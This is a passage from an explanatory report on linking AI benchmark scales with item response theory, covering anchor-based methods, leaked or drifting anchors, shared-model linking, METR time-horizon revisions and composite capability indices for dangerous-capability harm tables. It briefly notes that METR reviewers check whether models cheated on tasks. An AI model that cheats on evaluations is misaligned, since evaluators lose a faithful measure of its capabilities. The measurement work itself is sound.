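Haebara's method compares the probabilities of solving each anchor one at a time. The Stocking–Lord method adds up the probabilities and compares the expected number of anchors solved, so opposite errors can cancel. Suppose that at some ability two anchors have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 in the old calibration and 0.5 and 0.5 in the converted one. The expected number solved is one in both calibrations, so the Stocking–Lord discrepancy at that ability is zero, while the Haebara discrepancy is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

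Briggs simulated two 20-item tests that shared ten items, with 500 students taking each test. The methods recovered the second group's abilities as follows.

| Method | Average of second group | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Mean/sigma | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Mean/mean (A from the average slopes) | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Stocking–Lord | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Fixed-parameter calibration | 0.50 | 0.71 |
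| Joint calibration | 0.50 | 0.72 |

This is a single simulated dataset, so small differences between the rows mean little. However, the poor result for mean/sigma is consistent with earlier work. In *Comparison of Three IRT Linking Procedures in the Random Groups Equating Design*, Lee and Ban (2007) report that previous research favours the curve methods over those that use only averages and standard deviations.

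The curve methods reduce the effect of badly estimated items, but they still assume that the anchors behave the same way in both groups. *Bias-reduced Haebara and Stocking-Lord linking* (Robitzsch, 2024) shows that when this assumption fails, both methods can misestimate the spread of abilities and, to a smaller extent, the average.

### Separate, joint and fixed-parameter calibration

The last two rows of the table come from methods that do not calculate A and B. Joint calibration puts all the answers into one large table, with gaps where a group did not take an item, and estimates all the item parameters and abilities at once. Each anchor gets a single difficulty and slope, so all the results come out on one scale. This makes full use of the data, but it re-estimates the old items and abilities whenever someone adds a benchmark. The rows of the harm table, at −0.92, 0 and 0.92, would move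 each time, and evaluators would have to recalculate them.

Joint calibration can also fail to reach a stable solution. In *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests*, Fischer, Rohm and colleagues (2021) simulated four successive 25-item tests with 500 or 3,000 test-takers and three to nine anchor items shared by neighbouring tests. They used the Rasch model, which gives every item the same slope. Only 813 of their 1,600 joint calibrations (50.8%) reached a stable solution, while every separate calibration did. Benchmarks that share few items could have the same problem.

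Fixed-parameter calibration holds the anchors' difficulties and slopes at their old values and estimates only the new items and the new group's abilities. This puts the results on the old scale without moving anything already on it, which suits a harm table. But the analyst has to let the average and spread of the new group's abilities vary. Quantargo's *fixedCalib*, a manual page for one of mirt's functions, recommends the function only when the new test-takers have similar abilities to the old ones, and suggests a more flexible function for other cases. Newer AI models are usually much stronger than older ones, so assuming similar abilities would tend to make the successor's items look easier than they are.

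Holding the anchors fixed also makes no allowance for an anchor that fits the IRT model badly. Fischer and colleagues cite earlier work, with 50,000 test-takers and 39 anchors, in which fixed-parameter calibration performed better than the other methods when ability rose sharply but worse when items did not fit the model. In their own simulation, which was smaller, fixing the anchors and matching average difficulties gave almost the same results. Lee and Ban compared the three kinds of calibration on simulated admissions tests and found that all of them performed reasonably well in general. Their links assumed that two groups were equally able, and when the groups were not, the best method depended on which group was more able.

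Separate calibration has a practical advantage for a first link between two benchmarks because it gives two independent estimates of each anchor's difficulty. A disagreement between them is the main sign that something has affected the item.

### What one leaked anchor does

AI developers train models on text from the internet, which can include benchmark items and their solutions. Suppose that anchor S, the hardest of the four, has leaked this way. Many newer models solve it from memory, so its estimated difficulty in the new calibration is −1.6 instead of 0. The other three anchors are unaffected.

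The difficulties are now −2.4, −1.6, −0.8 and −1.6, with a mean of −1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.566. Mean/sigma gives A = 1.118 / 0.566 = 1.98 and B = 0.5 + 1.98 × 1.6 = 3.66. The successor's difficulty on the old scale rises from 2 to 3.66, and its slope falls from 1 to 0.63.

The faulty link raises the estimated ability of a model that scores 25% on the successor from 0.90 to 1.93. The correct estimate is just inside the harm table, but the faulty one is more than a full row beyond the top, where the table gives only a lower bound of 35%. The error arises because the analyst mistook memorised answers for skill, and so concluded that the newer models are very strong and that a test on which they do poorly must be very hard.

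This error overstates the danger, but an anchor can also change in the other direction. If an old hacking task depends on software that no longer runs properly, newer models will fail it more often than they should. The link would then tend to understate their abilities and the harm they could do.

### Finding anchors that have changed

Examining bodies face this problem when too many candidates have seen a question or a new curriculum has made it easier. He and Cui (2020), in *Evaluating Robust Scale Transformation Methods With Multiple Outlying Common Items*, converted the new estimates, compared them with the old ones, and dropped any anchor whose difficulty or slope differed by more than 0.5. They made their first conversion with Stocking–Lord, but the check works the same way after mean/sigma. Applied to the difficulties in the example, it gives the following results.

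| Anchor | Old difficulty | Converted with the faulty link | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1 | −1.08 | −0.08 |
| Q | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| R | 1 | 2.08 | 1.08 |
| S | 2 | 0.50 | −1.50 |

The check flags S, but it also flags R, because S, the leaked item, has distorted the conversion used to judge the others. Statisticians call this swamping. In the opposite problem, masking, several changed items keep one another from being flagged. Dropping both R and S restores A = 1.25 and B = 2 in this example. With real data, the link would then rest on the two easiest anchors, which provide the least information about strong models. It is better to drop only the worst anchor, S, and recalculate, after which R fits perfectly.

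Another approach keeps all the anchors but gives the odd ones less weight. Methods that minimise squared differences, such as Haebara's, shift the whole conversion to reduce one very large gap. Minimising absolute differences instead gives such a gap much less influence. In the example, the sum of absolute gaps between old and converted difficulties is smallest when A is exactly 1.25 and B is exactly 2. That conversion fits the three sound anchors and leaves S far off.

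He and Cui tested such a method, which they call least absolute values, on simulated tests with 15 anchors. When three anchors had become easier by 0.5 to 1, an untreated link misjudged B by 0.156 on average. Dropping anchors by the 0.5 rule cut the error to 0.040, and least absolute values cut it to 0.011. When the three had become easier by only 0.1 to 0.5, the 0.5 rule barely helped, cutting the error from 0.069 to 0.065, while least absolute values cut it to 0.013. The weighted method is therefore the safer default for a benchmark that may have partly leaked. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) applies a similar robust method to item collections that keep growing, after filtering the anchors. It calculates A and B once for each of many plausible sets of item parameters, so that uncertainty about the link carries over into the results.

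Stricter screening is not always better, because every dropped anchor leaves the link with less data. In *Finding Stability*, Steedle (2022) linked a form of the ACT admissions test to itself using real data from two different years. The correct conversion was known, because every score should convert to itself. Steedle drew a quarter of the items as anchors 100 times and compared five screening methods. Each draw for the English test had 19 anchors.

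| Screening method | What it compares | Anchors dropped, average of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| ACT difference | Changes in item parameters, against the range usual in past ACT data | 0.4 |
| Delta | Share of test-takers who solved each item, on a transformed scale | 0.6 |
| d² | Squared gap between an item's two curves | 1.2 |
| Robust z | Change in an item's parameter, against the median change | 2.9 |
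| Lord's chi-square | Change in slope and difficulty, against their estimated error | 7.3 |

The ACT difference and Delta methods gave the smallest overall error and also dropped the fewest anchors. Lord's chi-square dropped the most, probably because with more than 2,000 test-takers even trivial changes become statistically significant. A new benchmark has no past data to define a usual range, which leaves Delta as the natural first choice. Robust z is also easy to calculate. For slopes it is

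z = (D − median of D) / (0.74 × interquartile range of D)

where D is the change in the logarithm of an item's slope, and the interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the changes. The analyst flags an anchor if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A few leaked anchors hardly affect the median or the middle half, so they cannot easily hide themselves.

Fixed-parameter calibration holds each anchor at its old difficulty and gives no new estimate to compare it with, so the analyst has to free the anchor and re-estimate its difficulty. *How much item drift is too much?* calls the difference between the fixed and freed values "displacement" and describes freeing badly displaced anchors as common practice.

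Researchers have begun to screen anchors for language models too. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) chose anchors with Lord's chi-square and then checked them with two methods that need no IRT scale. Over nearly 160 items, the rankings from these two methods correlated positively but weakly with Lord's ranking (0.36 and 0.24), so an anchor that passes one test may still be unsound. One of the two methods, the Mantel–Haenszel test, also gave no result for about a third of the item-language combinations.

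Comparing anchors with one another can't reveal a change that affects all of them equally. If all four anchors in the example leaked and each looked 0.8 easier on the new scale, A would still be 1.25 and every converted difficulty would match its old value. But B would be 3 instead of 2, and the model that scored 25% would be placed at 1.90, almost as far off as with the single leaked anchor. Some newer methods don't need a chosen set of anchors and instead, for instance, compare the distances between items. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of the field, points out that these methods still need assumptions to put both groups on one scale. To detect a leak that affects every anchor, evaluators need outside evidence, such as results on rewritten versions of the anchors that no model can have seen.

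### Anchors on a growing set of benchmarks

The largest test of anchors on AI benchmarks so far is *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, April 2026). Its aim was to add new datasets to a collection without rerunning every earlier model. It used existing results for 395 models on the six datasets of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, and for 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

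The researchers started with one dataset and fitted an IRT model to the answers of a group of reference models, giving each reference model several abilities instead of one. They then grouped similar items and kept the most typical item of each group as an anchor. For each further dataset, they held the existing anchors' parameters fixed, estimated those of the new items, and chose new anchors. They predicted a new model's score on the full newest dataset from its answers to only the anchors collected so far.

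With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error stayed low as the chain grew. The predicted ranking of models correlated with the true one at 0.94 on the Leaderboard and 0.98 on MMLU. Averaging a model's score on 100 random items gave correlations of 0.91 and 0.98, so IRT had only a small advantage at that size. The advantage was larger with few anchors. With 25 per dataset on the Leaderboard, the correlation was 0.88 for fixed-parameter calibration and 0.82 for random items.

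The number of reference models also mattered. On the Leaderboard, results were unstable with 25 models and became reliable only at about 100, while on MMLU 25 were enough. A dangerous-capability benchmark may have results for far fewer models than that.

Habba and colleagues added the datasets in random order rather than from easy to hard, so their test never included a step to a dataset much harder than all the earlier ones, which is the case that matters most for harm tables. Each new model also answered anchors from the newest dataset as well as the older ones. The small error therefore shows that 100 items can represent a whole dataset, but not that old items alone can predict how a new model will perform on a much harder one.

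### Extending the scale with harder items

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, published in May 2026, deals with models that are too strong or too weak for the existing anchors. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) built separate scales for four behaviours: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following instructions with constraints, and sticking to the truth when a user pushes back. "Ability" on the first scale therefore means a tendency to refuse harmful requests.

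A panel of nine models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, attempted every candidate item 40 times. Wang and colleagues kept an item as an anchor if at least one panel model passed it in 20–80% of its attempts. The panel's average pass rate would have been a worse criterion. If eight models always pass an item and the ninth always fails it, the average is 89%, but the item provides almost no information about any model's exact ability. The filter left between 183 and 416 anchors per scale. The researchers then estimated the anchors' difficulties with the Rasch model and held those estimates fixed.

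A new model first answers the anchors. If its estimated ability falls outside the panel's range, a search program writes new items by combining a plain request with features that make the request harder, such as a role-play or a length limit. The program looks for items that the new model passes about half the time. The panel then attempts these items too, which puts their difficulties on the existing scale.

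The panel can do this even for a model much stronger than its members, because it tries each item many times. On the scale for refusing harmful requests, the panel's abilities ranged from −0.76 to 1.05, while the ability of the new model, Falcon-H1R-7B, was 3.28. For an item of difficulty 3.28, the Rasch model predicts that the strongest panel member would pass about 10% of the time, or four times in 40 attempts, and that the weakest would pass less than once on average. The new difficulty estimate therefore depends on a few successes, and on the assumption that the Rasch curve still holds so far above the panel's abilities.

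Wang and colleagues completed the extension in six cases, and the results give some reason for caution. In four cases, the new items changed the estimated ability by 0.17 or less. In the other two, both involving Falcon-H1R-7B, the changes were 0.32 and 0.38, more than ten times the stated standard errors of about 0.03. Those standard errors are calculated as if the items' difficulties were known, so they leave out any error in the scale itself.

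The same idea could be applied to a saturated benchmark by writing new items that are harder than the old ones and easier than most of the successor's. Weaker and stronger models could both get some of these items right and some wrong. The new items would have to test the same skill as both benchmarks, or the link would partly depend on a different ability.

### Choosing anchors from a saturated benchmark

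A saturated benchmark has few usable anchors because most of its items are too easy for the newer models. Suppose each anchor in the example has a slope of 1.5, the average older model has ability 0, and the average newer model has ability 2.

| Anchor | Old difficulty | Average older model solves it | Average newer model solves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1 | 82% | 99% |
| Q | 0 | 50% | 95% |
| R | 1 | 18% | 82% |
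| S | 2 | 5% | 50% |

If twenty newer models of ability 2 each attempted anchor P once, there would be an 80% chance that all of them solved it. If they did, the new calibration could not give P a finite difficulty, for the same reason that a perfect score gives no finite ability. The chance that all twenty succeed is 38% for Q and only 2% for R. The anchors therefore have to come from the hardest items of the old benchmark.

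The hardest items have the opposite weakness. Only one older model in twenty solved S, so the estimate of its difficulty from the older models depends on only a handful of successes. R is the best compromise because its difficulty is halfway between the two groups' abilities. Fischer and colleagues likewise placed their simulated anchors between the abilities of the two groups being linked. But in the German school tests they imitated, average ability rose by only 0.3 to 0.7 logits (the units of the exponent a(θ − b)) between neighbouring tests. The two groups of invented models are 2 × 1.5 = 3 logits apart, so far fewer items suit both.

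Hard items are also more likely to be faulty. If the answer key is wrong, models that solve the item correctly get no credit, and the item looks extremely difficult. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the answers of 114 models to look for mislabelled items among 20,986 multiple-choice questions. Evaluators can run a similar check before relying on an old benchmark's hardest tasks.

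These considerations, together with the practice of examining bodies, suggest some rules:

- Use items that some models in each group solve and some fail. Repeated attempts show this more reliably than single ones.
- Use at least 20 anchors, or 20% of the test, the traditional minimum that Moses reports. Fischer and colleagues advise going above 20% when items don't fit the IRT model well.
- Cover the range of topics and usable difficulties. When Habba and colleagues simply took the items with the steepest slopes, their predictions became much worse.
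- Check the answer keys, and make sure the tasks still run.
- Prefer items that have never been public, and screen all of them again after calibration.
- Run each item independently. This avoids a problem that schools have with pupils who tire or make less effort on a separate block of anchors.

These rules are hard to satisfy with Cybench. Twenty anchors would be half of its 40 tasks, and a fifth of CyberGym's items would be more tasks than Cybench contains. Claude Mythos Preview never failed a Cybench task it was given, so its answers could not be used to estimate any anchor's difficulty. The newer group would have to be somewhat weaker models, such as GPT-5.5, which still fail some of the old tasks and can already solve some of the new ones. Evaluators who can run these models on the anchors could usually run them on both benchmarks in full.

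## Linking through shared models

A benchmark and its successor often have no items in common, as with Cybench and CyberGym, so there are no shared items to use as anchors. Evaluators can still align the two benchmarks by running the same AI models on both. In this design, called common-model linking, the models serve as the anchors. Their abilities are the same on both benchmarks, so if they average 70% on one and 20% on the other, the second is harder, and the gap shows how much harder.

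### From two sets of scores to one scale

The calculation needs only overall scores. Suppose both benchmarks follow the curve from the worked example. The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), and taking logits turns each curve into a straight line:

logit of old score = a_old × (θ − b_old)

logit of new score = a_new × (θ − b_new)

A shared model has the same ability θ in both equations. Solving the old benchmark's equation for θ and putting the result into the successor's gives

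logit of new score = m × (logit of old score) + c

where m = a_new / a_old and c = a_new × (b_old − b_new). On a graph of one logit against the other, the shared models therefore lie on a straight line. Its steepness m and intercept c give the successor's slope and difficulty. Three invented models show how this works in the running example.

| Shared model | Old score | New score | Logit of old score | Logit of new score |
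|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 50% | 11.9% | 0 | −2 |
| L | 67.9% | 18.2% | 0.75 | −1.5 |
| M | 81.8% | 26.9% | 1.5 | −1 |

From one row to the next, the old logit rises by 0.75 and the new one by 0.5, so m is 0.5/0.75 = 0.667. Model K has an old logit of 0, so c equals its new logit, −2. The successor's slope is then 0.667 × 1.5 = 1 and its difficulty is 0 + 2/1 = 2. Both match the values from the four anchors.

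Real models scatter around the line. Ordinary regression would make the line too shallow, for the reason given earlier, so it is safer to take m from the ratio of the standard deviations of the two sets of logits. If evaluators have the models' answers to individual items, they can instead fit one IRT model to both benchmarks at once, as *BRIDGE* (2026) does for tasks from several benchmarks.

### Why AI models are easier to retest than people

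Exam boards sometimes have the same pupils sit two tests. Pupils tire, and practice on the first test can help them on the second, so boards often have half the group take the tests in reverse order. If the tests are weeks apart, pupils also learn in between. An AI model that starts every task in a fresh session does not tire or carry over what it learned from one test to the next.

Evaluators can also repeat the test to reduce the effect of luck. METR, a research non-profit, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it runs a new model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in total. This usually takes one or two weeks, because equipment fails and reviewers have to check whether the model cheated.

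Evaluators can often run older models on a new benchmark years after their release, but companies do withdraw some models. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. According to METR (2026), some of the others were no longer available, some needed major changes to their tools, and some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. METR had run two models, a version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks before the models were withdrawn. Evaluators who expect a benchmark to saturate should likewise run models on a harder one before they are withdrawn. Open-weight models are the safest choice, because evaluators can keep their own copies.

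The two sets of scores must come from the same version of each model. METR originally estimated time horizons of 5.4 and 8.5 minutes for two versions of GPT-4, so a table that lists both as "GPT-4" could introduce a large error. The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, should also stay the same. METR ran five models on its original tasks under two scaffolds, and two models scored significantly higher under the older one. GPT-4o's estimated horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old scaffold and 6.0 minutes with the new one.

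Prompts and computing budgets matter for the same reason, though using the same budget on both benchmarks isn't always fair. A limit on how much text a model can produce may be enough for a short puzzle but stop the model halfway through searching a large codebase, which would make the successor look harder than it is. Evaluators can check for this by raising the limit on a few tasks and seeing whether scores improve.

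### The overlap window

A shared model helps link the two benchmarks only if its score on each still varies clearly with ability. Suppose evaluators accept scores between 10% and 90%. Since ln(0.9 / 0.1) is 2.20, each benchmark's usable range extends 2.20 / a on either side of its difficulty.

| Benchmark | Ability at a score of 10% | Ability at a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Old (difficulty 0, slope 1.5) | −1.46 | 1.46 |
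| Successor (difficulty 2, slope 1) | −0.20 | 4.20 |

Both scores are in range only for abilities from −0.20 to 1.46. Models in this overlap window score 43–90% on the old benchmark and 10–37% on the successor. Weaker models fail nearly everything on the successor, and stronger models solve nearly everything on the old benchmark. If evaluators accept only scores between 20% and 80%, the window narrows to abilities from 0.61 to 0.92.

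The window contains the top two rows of the harm table, at abilities of 0 and 0.92, but not the bottom row, at −0.92, where a model would score about 5% on the successor. For a multiple-choice benchmark, the lower limit must also be well above the score expected from guessing.

Real models can easily fall outside the window. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well within range on CyberGym, but its perfect average on Cybench makes it useless for linking the two. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved about half of Cybench, is a better candidate if it also scores above the floor on CyberGym.

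Scores near the ceiling are risky even when they give a finite estimate, because the shape of the fitted curve then matters more than the data. METR (2026) illustrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon of 12 hours was close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the changed results were strictly better. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve shallow, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length.

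A similar problem arises when only a benchmark's overall score is available. For such benchmarks, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) assumes a typical slope and warns of large errors for horizons far from the benchmark's median task length.

Choosing models by the same scores that go into the link can also bias it. A model whose true score is 92% may get into the window because it scored 89% on an unlucky run. Evaluators can avoid this by using earlier runs to choose the models and new runs to calculate the link.

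### How precise a link a few models can give

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined two links based on very few shared models. Costa had set out to forecast AI progress from public data, but only seven of the 62 AI systems in the sample, which runs to 12 August 2026, had both of the measurements needed: an estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR time horizon. METR was also the source of 52 of the 71 quantitative results. Costa therefore audited the data instead, and as part of the audit examined what happens when a new benchmark replaces an old one.

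One link connects METR's Time Horizon 1.0 to its January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1. Costa fitted a line to the logarithms of seven models' horizons:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

If β were 1, the revision would have multiplied every horizon by the same factor. Costa found a β of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021–1.390), so a model with twice another's old horizon would have about 2.3 times the other's new horizon. Leaving out one model at a time gave β values between 1.126 and 1.275. When β isn't 1, analysts can't convert old horizons by multiplying them all by one number. Linking is still possible, as in the running example, where m is 0.667.

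For the other link, Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. The slope of the line relating the two benchmarks depended on how Costa expressed the scores. The invented models K, L and M show the same effect.

| How the scores are expressed | MMLU to MMLU-Pro | Models K, L and M |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 0.976 | 0.67 |
| Probits (a similar transformation based on the normal distribution) | 1.043 | 0.62 |
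| Plain percentages | 1.312 | 0.47 |
| Logarithms of the percentages | 1.984 | 1.63 |

In logits, MMLU-Pro seems to separate the models about as much as MMLU did, whereas in logarithms it seems to separate them twice as much. The scores are the same, but the two transformations differ in how much a gain near the top of the scale counts compared with an equal gain lower down. Logits and probits suit scores that can't go below 0% or above 100%, but Costa notes that this doesn't make either of them the correct choice. Only logits give a perfectly straight line in the running example, because the example assumes a logistic curve. With six real models, it is hard to tell which transformation fits best.

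With only six or seven shared models, the steepness is also uncertain. Costa calculated that the steepness would have to differ from 1 by about 25% for either link to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The interval for MMLU in logits, 0.793–1.159, includes 1 but also clearly shallower and steeper lines. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would require 23 shared models for the MMLU link and 31 for the METR link.

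These numbers assume that additional models would scatter around the line as much as the existing ones, and that their scores would be equally spread out. The standard error of the line's steepness is roughly

standard error ≈ scatter around the line / (√n × standard deviation of the old scores)

where n is the number of shared models and the old scores are in the units used for the line. Doubling the spread of the models' scores therefore helps as much as testing four times as many models. METR's horizons ranged from a few minutes to several hours. A saturated benchmark and its successor can share only models from the overlap window, which limits the spread, so they may need more than 31.

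A 10% error in the line's steepness matters much more for models far from those that determined the line. Suppose the estimated line passes correctly through the middle of the overlap window, but m is 0.6 instead of 0.667. A model that scores 25% on the successor then gets an estimated ability of 0.93 instead of 0.90, while a model that scores 80% gets 3.69 instead of 3.39.

Costa acknowledges several limits. The links use a small number of models, included only because they had results on both benchmarks. The regression assumes the old scores have no error, which tends to make the line too shallow. MMLU-Pro also changed the kind of questions, the number of answer options and the amount of reasoning required, so the comparison tests the assumptions of linking but can't establish that the two benchmarks are equivalent.

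### What METR changed

The two versions of METR's benchmark share many tasks as well as models, so the revision wasn't a pure case of common-model linking. By METR's account, it added 73 tasks to the original 170 and removed 15. It changed the definition, the estimated human time or both for 53 of the 155 it kept, which left 102 unchanged. Luck on those 102 tasks affects both estimates in the same direction, so two benchmarks with no shared tasks would probably show more scatter.

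METR's comparison lists both estimates for seven models, presumably the seven that Costa used.

| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
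| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

Applying Costa's regression to these figures gives a steepness of about 1.26 instead of 1.206. The difference may come from an error that METR corrected in March 2026, after publishing the table. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models, which would make the line shallower.

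A more serious problem is that the result depends on the two versions of GPT-4. Without them, the line through the other five models has a slope of about 1.03, which is almost a uniform change. Leaving out one model at a time can't reveal this, because at least one version of GPT-4 always remains and keeps the line from moving much.

GPT-4's horizons also fall where METR's scale is least reliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used IRT to estimate how hard METR's tasks are for AI models. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small difference in ability there can produce a large difference in horizon. The drop in GPT-4's horizon from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes may therefore reflect only a small change in measured ability, and much of the stretching that Costa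 found may come from using human time as the unit.

For models released since 2023, the revision still shortened the estimated doubling time of horizons from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and less to the change of scaffold. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

Another link will soon be needed. In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and it later marked estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did badly on some tasks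 that required judgement, such as designing useful evaluations. If those tasks draw on a different ability, shared models alone can't put them on the old scale.

### Why related models count as fewer

Costa's figures of 23 and 31 count each model as a separate piece of evidence. But models from one developer often share training data and methods, and a developer may train a small model to imitate a larger one's answers (distillation). If the larger model is better at the old benchmark's puzzles than its general ability would suggest, the smaller one probably will be too. Both then lie on the same side of the line, and testing the second model adds little information.

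Survey researchers have a formula for this situation:

effective number = n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of models, k the number in each family, and r the correlation between relatives' departures from the line. Twelve models from three developers, four from each, with a correlation of 0.5, count as 12 / 2.5, or about five independent models. With the same family size and correlation, it would take 58 to 78 related models to match 23 to 31 independent ones. The formula is exact for an average but only approximate for the slope of a line.

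METR's seven models come from two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two that determine the steepness are versions of the same model. Costa also cites simulations in which small or clustered samples of models made IRT results unstable.

METR deals with a similar problem among its tasks, many of which belong to families of near-variants. It gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of four counts as two tasks. Evaluators could weight models the same way. They could also leave out one developer at a time, instead of one model at a time, to see whether the link depends on a single company's methods. Adding a model from a new developer will usually help more than adding another version of a model already on the list.

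### When no model is in range on both

The overlap window can disappear. If the successor in the example had a difficulty of 4 instead of 2, a model would need an ability of 1.80 to score 10% on it, but the old benchmark's usable range ends at 1.46. No model could then get a useful score on both.

An intermediate benchmark can link the old benchmark to the hardest one. If it has difficulty 2 and slope 1, it shares the ability range from −0.20 to 1.46 with the old benchmark and the range from 1.80 to 4.20 with the hardest. Weaker models can then link it to the old benchmark and stronger models to the hardest one. Schools link tests for successive grades in the same way. Errors accumulate across the links, so if each link has an independent standard error of 0.2, the chain's standard error is about 0.28. All three benchmarks must also measure the same ability.

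If the successor has a wide range of difficulty, its easiest items can serve as the intermediate benchmark, so evaluators may not have to write a new one. Choosing these items by how long people need to solve them is better than choosing them by the shared models' performance, which would tend to pick items on which those models were lucky and make the subset look too easy.

Human time could also connect benchmarks that have no models in common. *BRIDGE* reports that the difficulty of tasks for AI models rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need, so two benchmarks with recorded human times might be placed on one scale. However, Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, and several of the Cybench tasks in the first harm table have first solve times in or near that range. Human times are therefore better suited to checking a link made through shared models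 than to replacing it.

A third possibility is to examine how a model solves the old items. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, from October 2026, tested this idea on past data. The researchers grouped models by half-year of release and called an item saturated if the three strongest models of one half-year all solved it. For each model from the next half-year, they tried to predict its ability on the remaining, harder items. They used only transcripts of saturated items that the model had solved, from a sample of up to 100.

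Pairwise judging, in which a language model compares transcripts, was the most successful method. The judge compared each new model with seven or eight earlier ones whose abilities on the harder items were known. It also compared the earlier models with one another, which showed how closely its preferences matched real differences in ability.

Across 16 new models and four fields, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used the earlier models' average ability. The 5.3-fold reduction mentioned earlier is in squared error; the typical error fell by a factor of only about 2.3, from 1.17 to 0.51 units of ability. The baseline is also easy to beat, because newer models are usually stronger than older ones. The improvement was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity, but not in science or mathematics.

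Such an estimate could make a model with full marks on the old benchmark usable as a shared model, because evaluators could pair its estimated ability on the old scale with its actual score on the successor. But the typical error of 0.51 is about half the range of estimated cybersecurity abilities among the eight models from early 2026, which ran from 1.11 to 2.12. The method can therefore show roughly where a generation of models stands, but it is much less reliable for separating models within that generation.

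The judge's failure on the first reasoning models is more worrying. In mathematics, its mean squared error in early 2025 was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models, whose abilities it underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37. If evaluators had used those estimates in a link, the successor benchmark would have looked too easy, and every later model measured on it would have seemed less able, and probably less dangerous, than it really was.

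Developers of commercial models often hide the reasoning text, which can also make the method less accurate. In cybersecurity, removing the reasoning text raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.75, and removing the record of the model's tool use raised the error to 0.79. In coding, pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six commercial models tested without their reasoning text. Evaluators who have no better shared models can use transcript estimates with wide error margins until an intermediate benchmark is available.

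## Linking through a composite capability index

An intermediate benchmark can link two benchmarks that are too far apart in difficulty to share useful models. A composite capability index extends this approach to many benchmarks. The analyst pools the scores of many models and jointly estimates one ability for each model and one curve for each benchmark. An old benchmark and its successor can then be placed on the same scale even if no model has taken both.

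### How a patchy table gives one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which range from common-sense questions to research-level mathematics. A complete table would have 6,802 cells, so about four in five were empty. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, assumed that every score follows the formula

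score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This is the whole-benchmark curve from the worked example with different letters, where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The computer starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values to keep the estimates stable. The calculation takes a few seconds.

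Empty cells matter less than one might expect. A model with only one score doesn't help compare the benchmarks, because its ability can always be set to reproduce that score exactly. If a model has five scores, one is in effect used to set its ability, and the other four help locate the benchmarks relative to one another. Across the whole table, subtracting one score for each of the 179 models leaves 1,324 − 179 = 1,145 scores for estimating 76 difficulties and slopes. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores. Including more of these models gave similar results but more outliers.

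The models therefore serve as anchors, as in common-model linking, but no single model needs to have been run on both of the benchmarks being linked. If model X has been run on benchmarks 1 and 2, and model Y on benchmarks 2 and 3, then benchmark 2 connects benchmarks 1 and 3.

The zero and unit of any IRT scale are conventions. Ho and colleagues set theirs by giving WinoGrande, an easy common-sense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year. Using other benchmarks as the reference made little difference.

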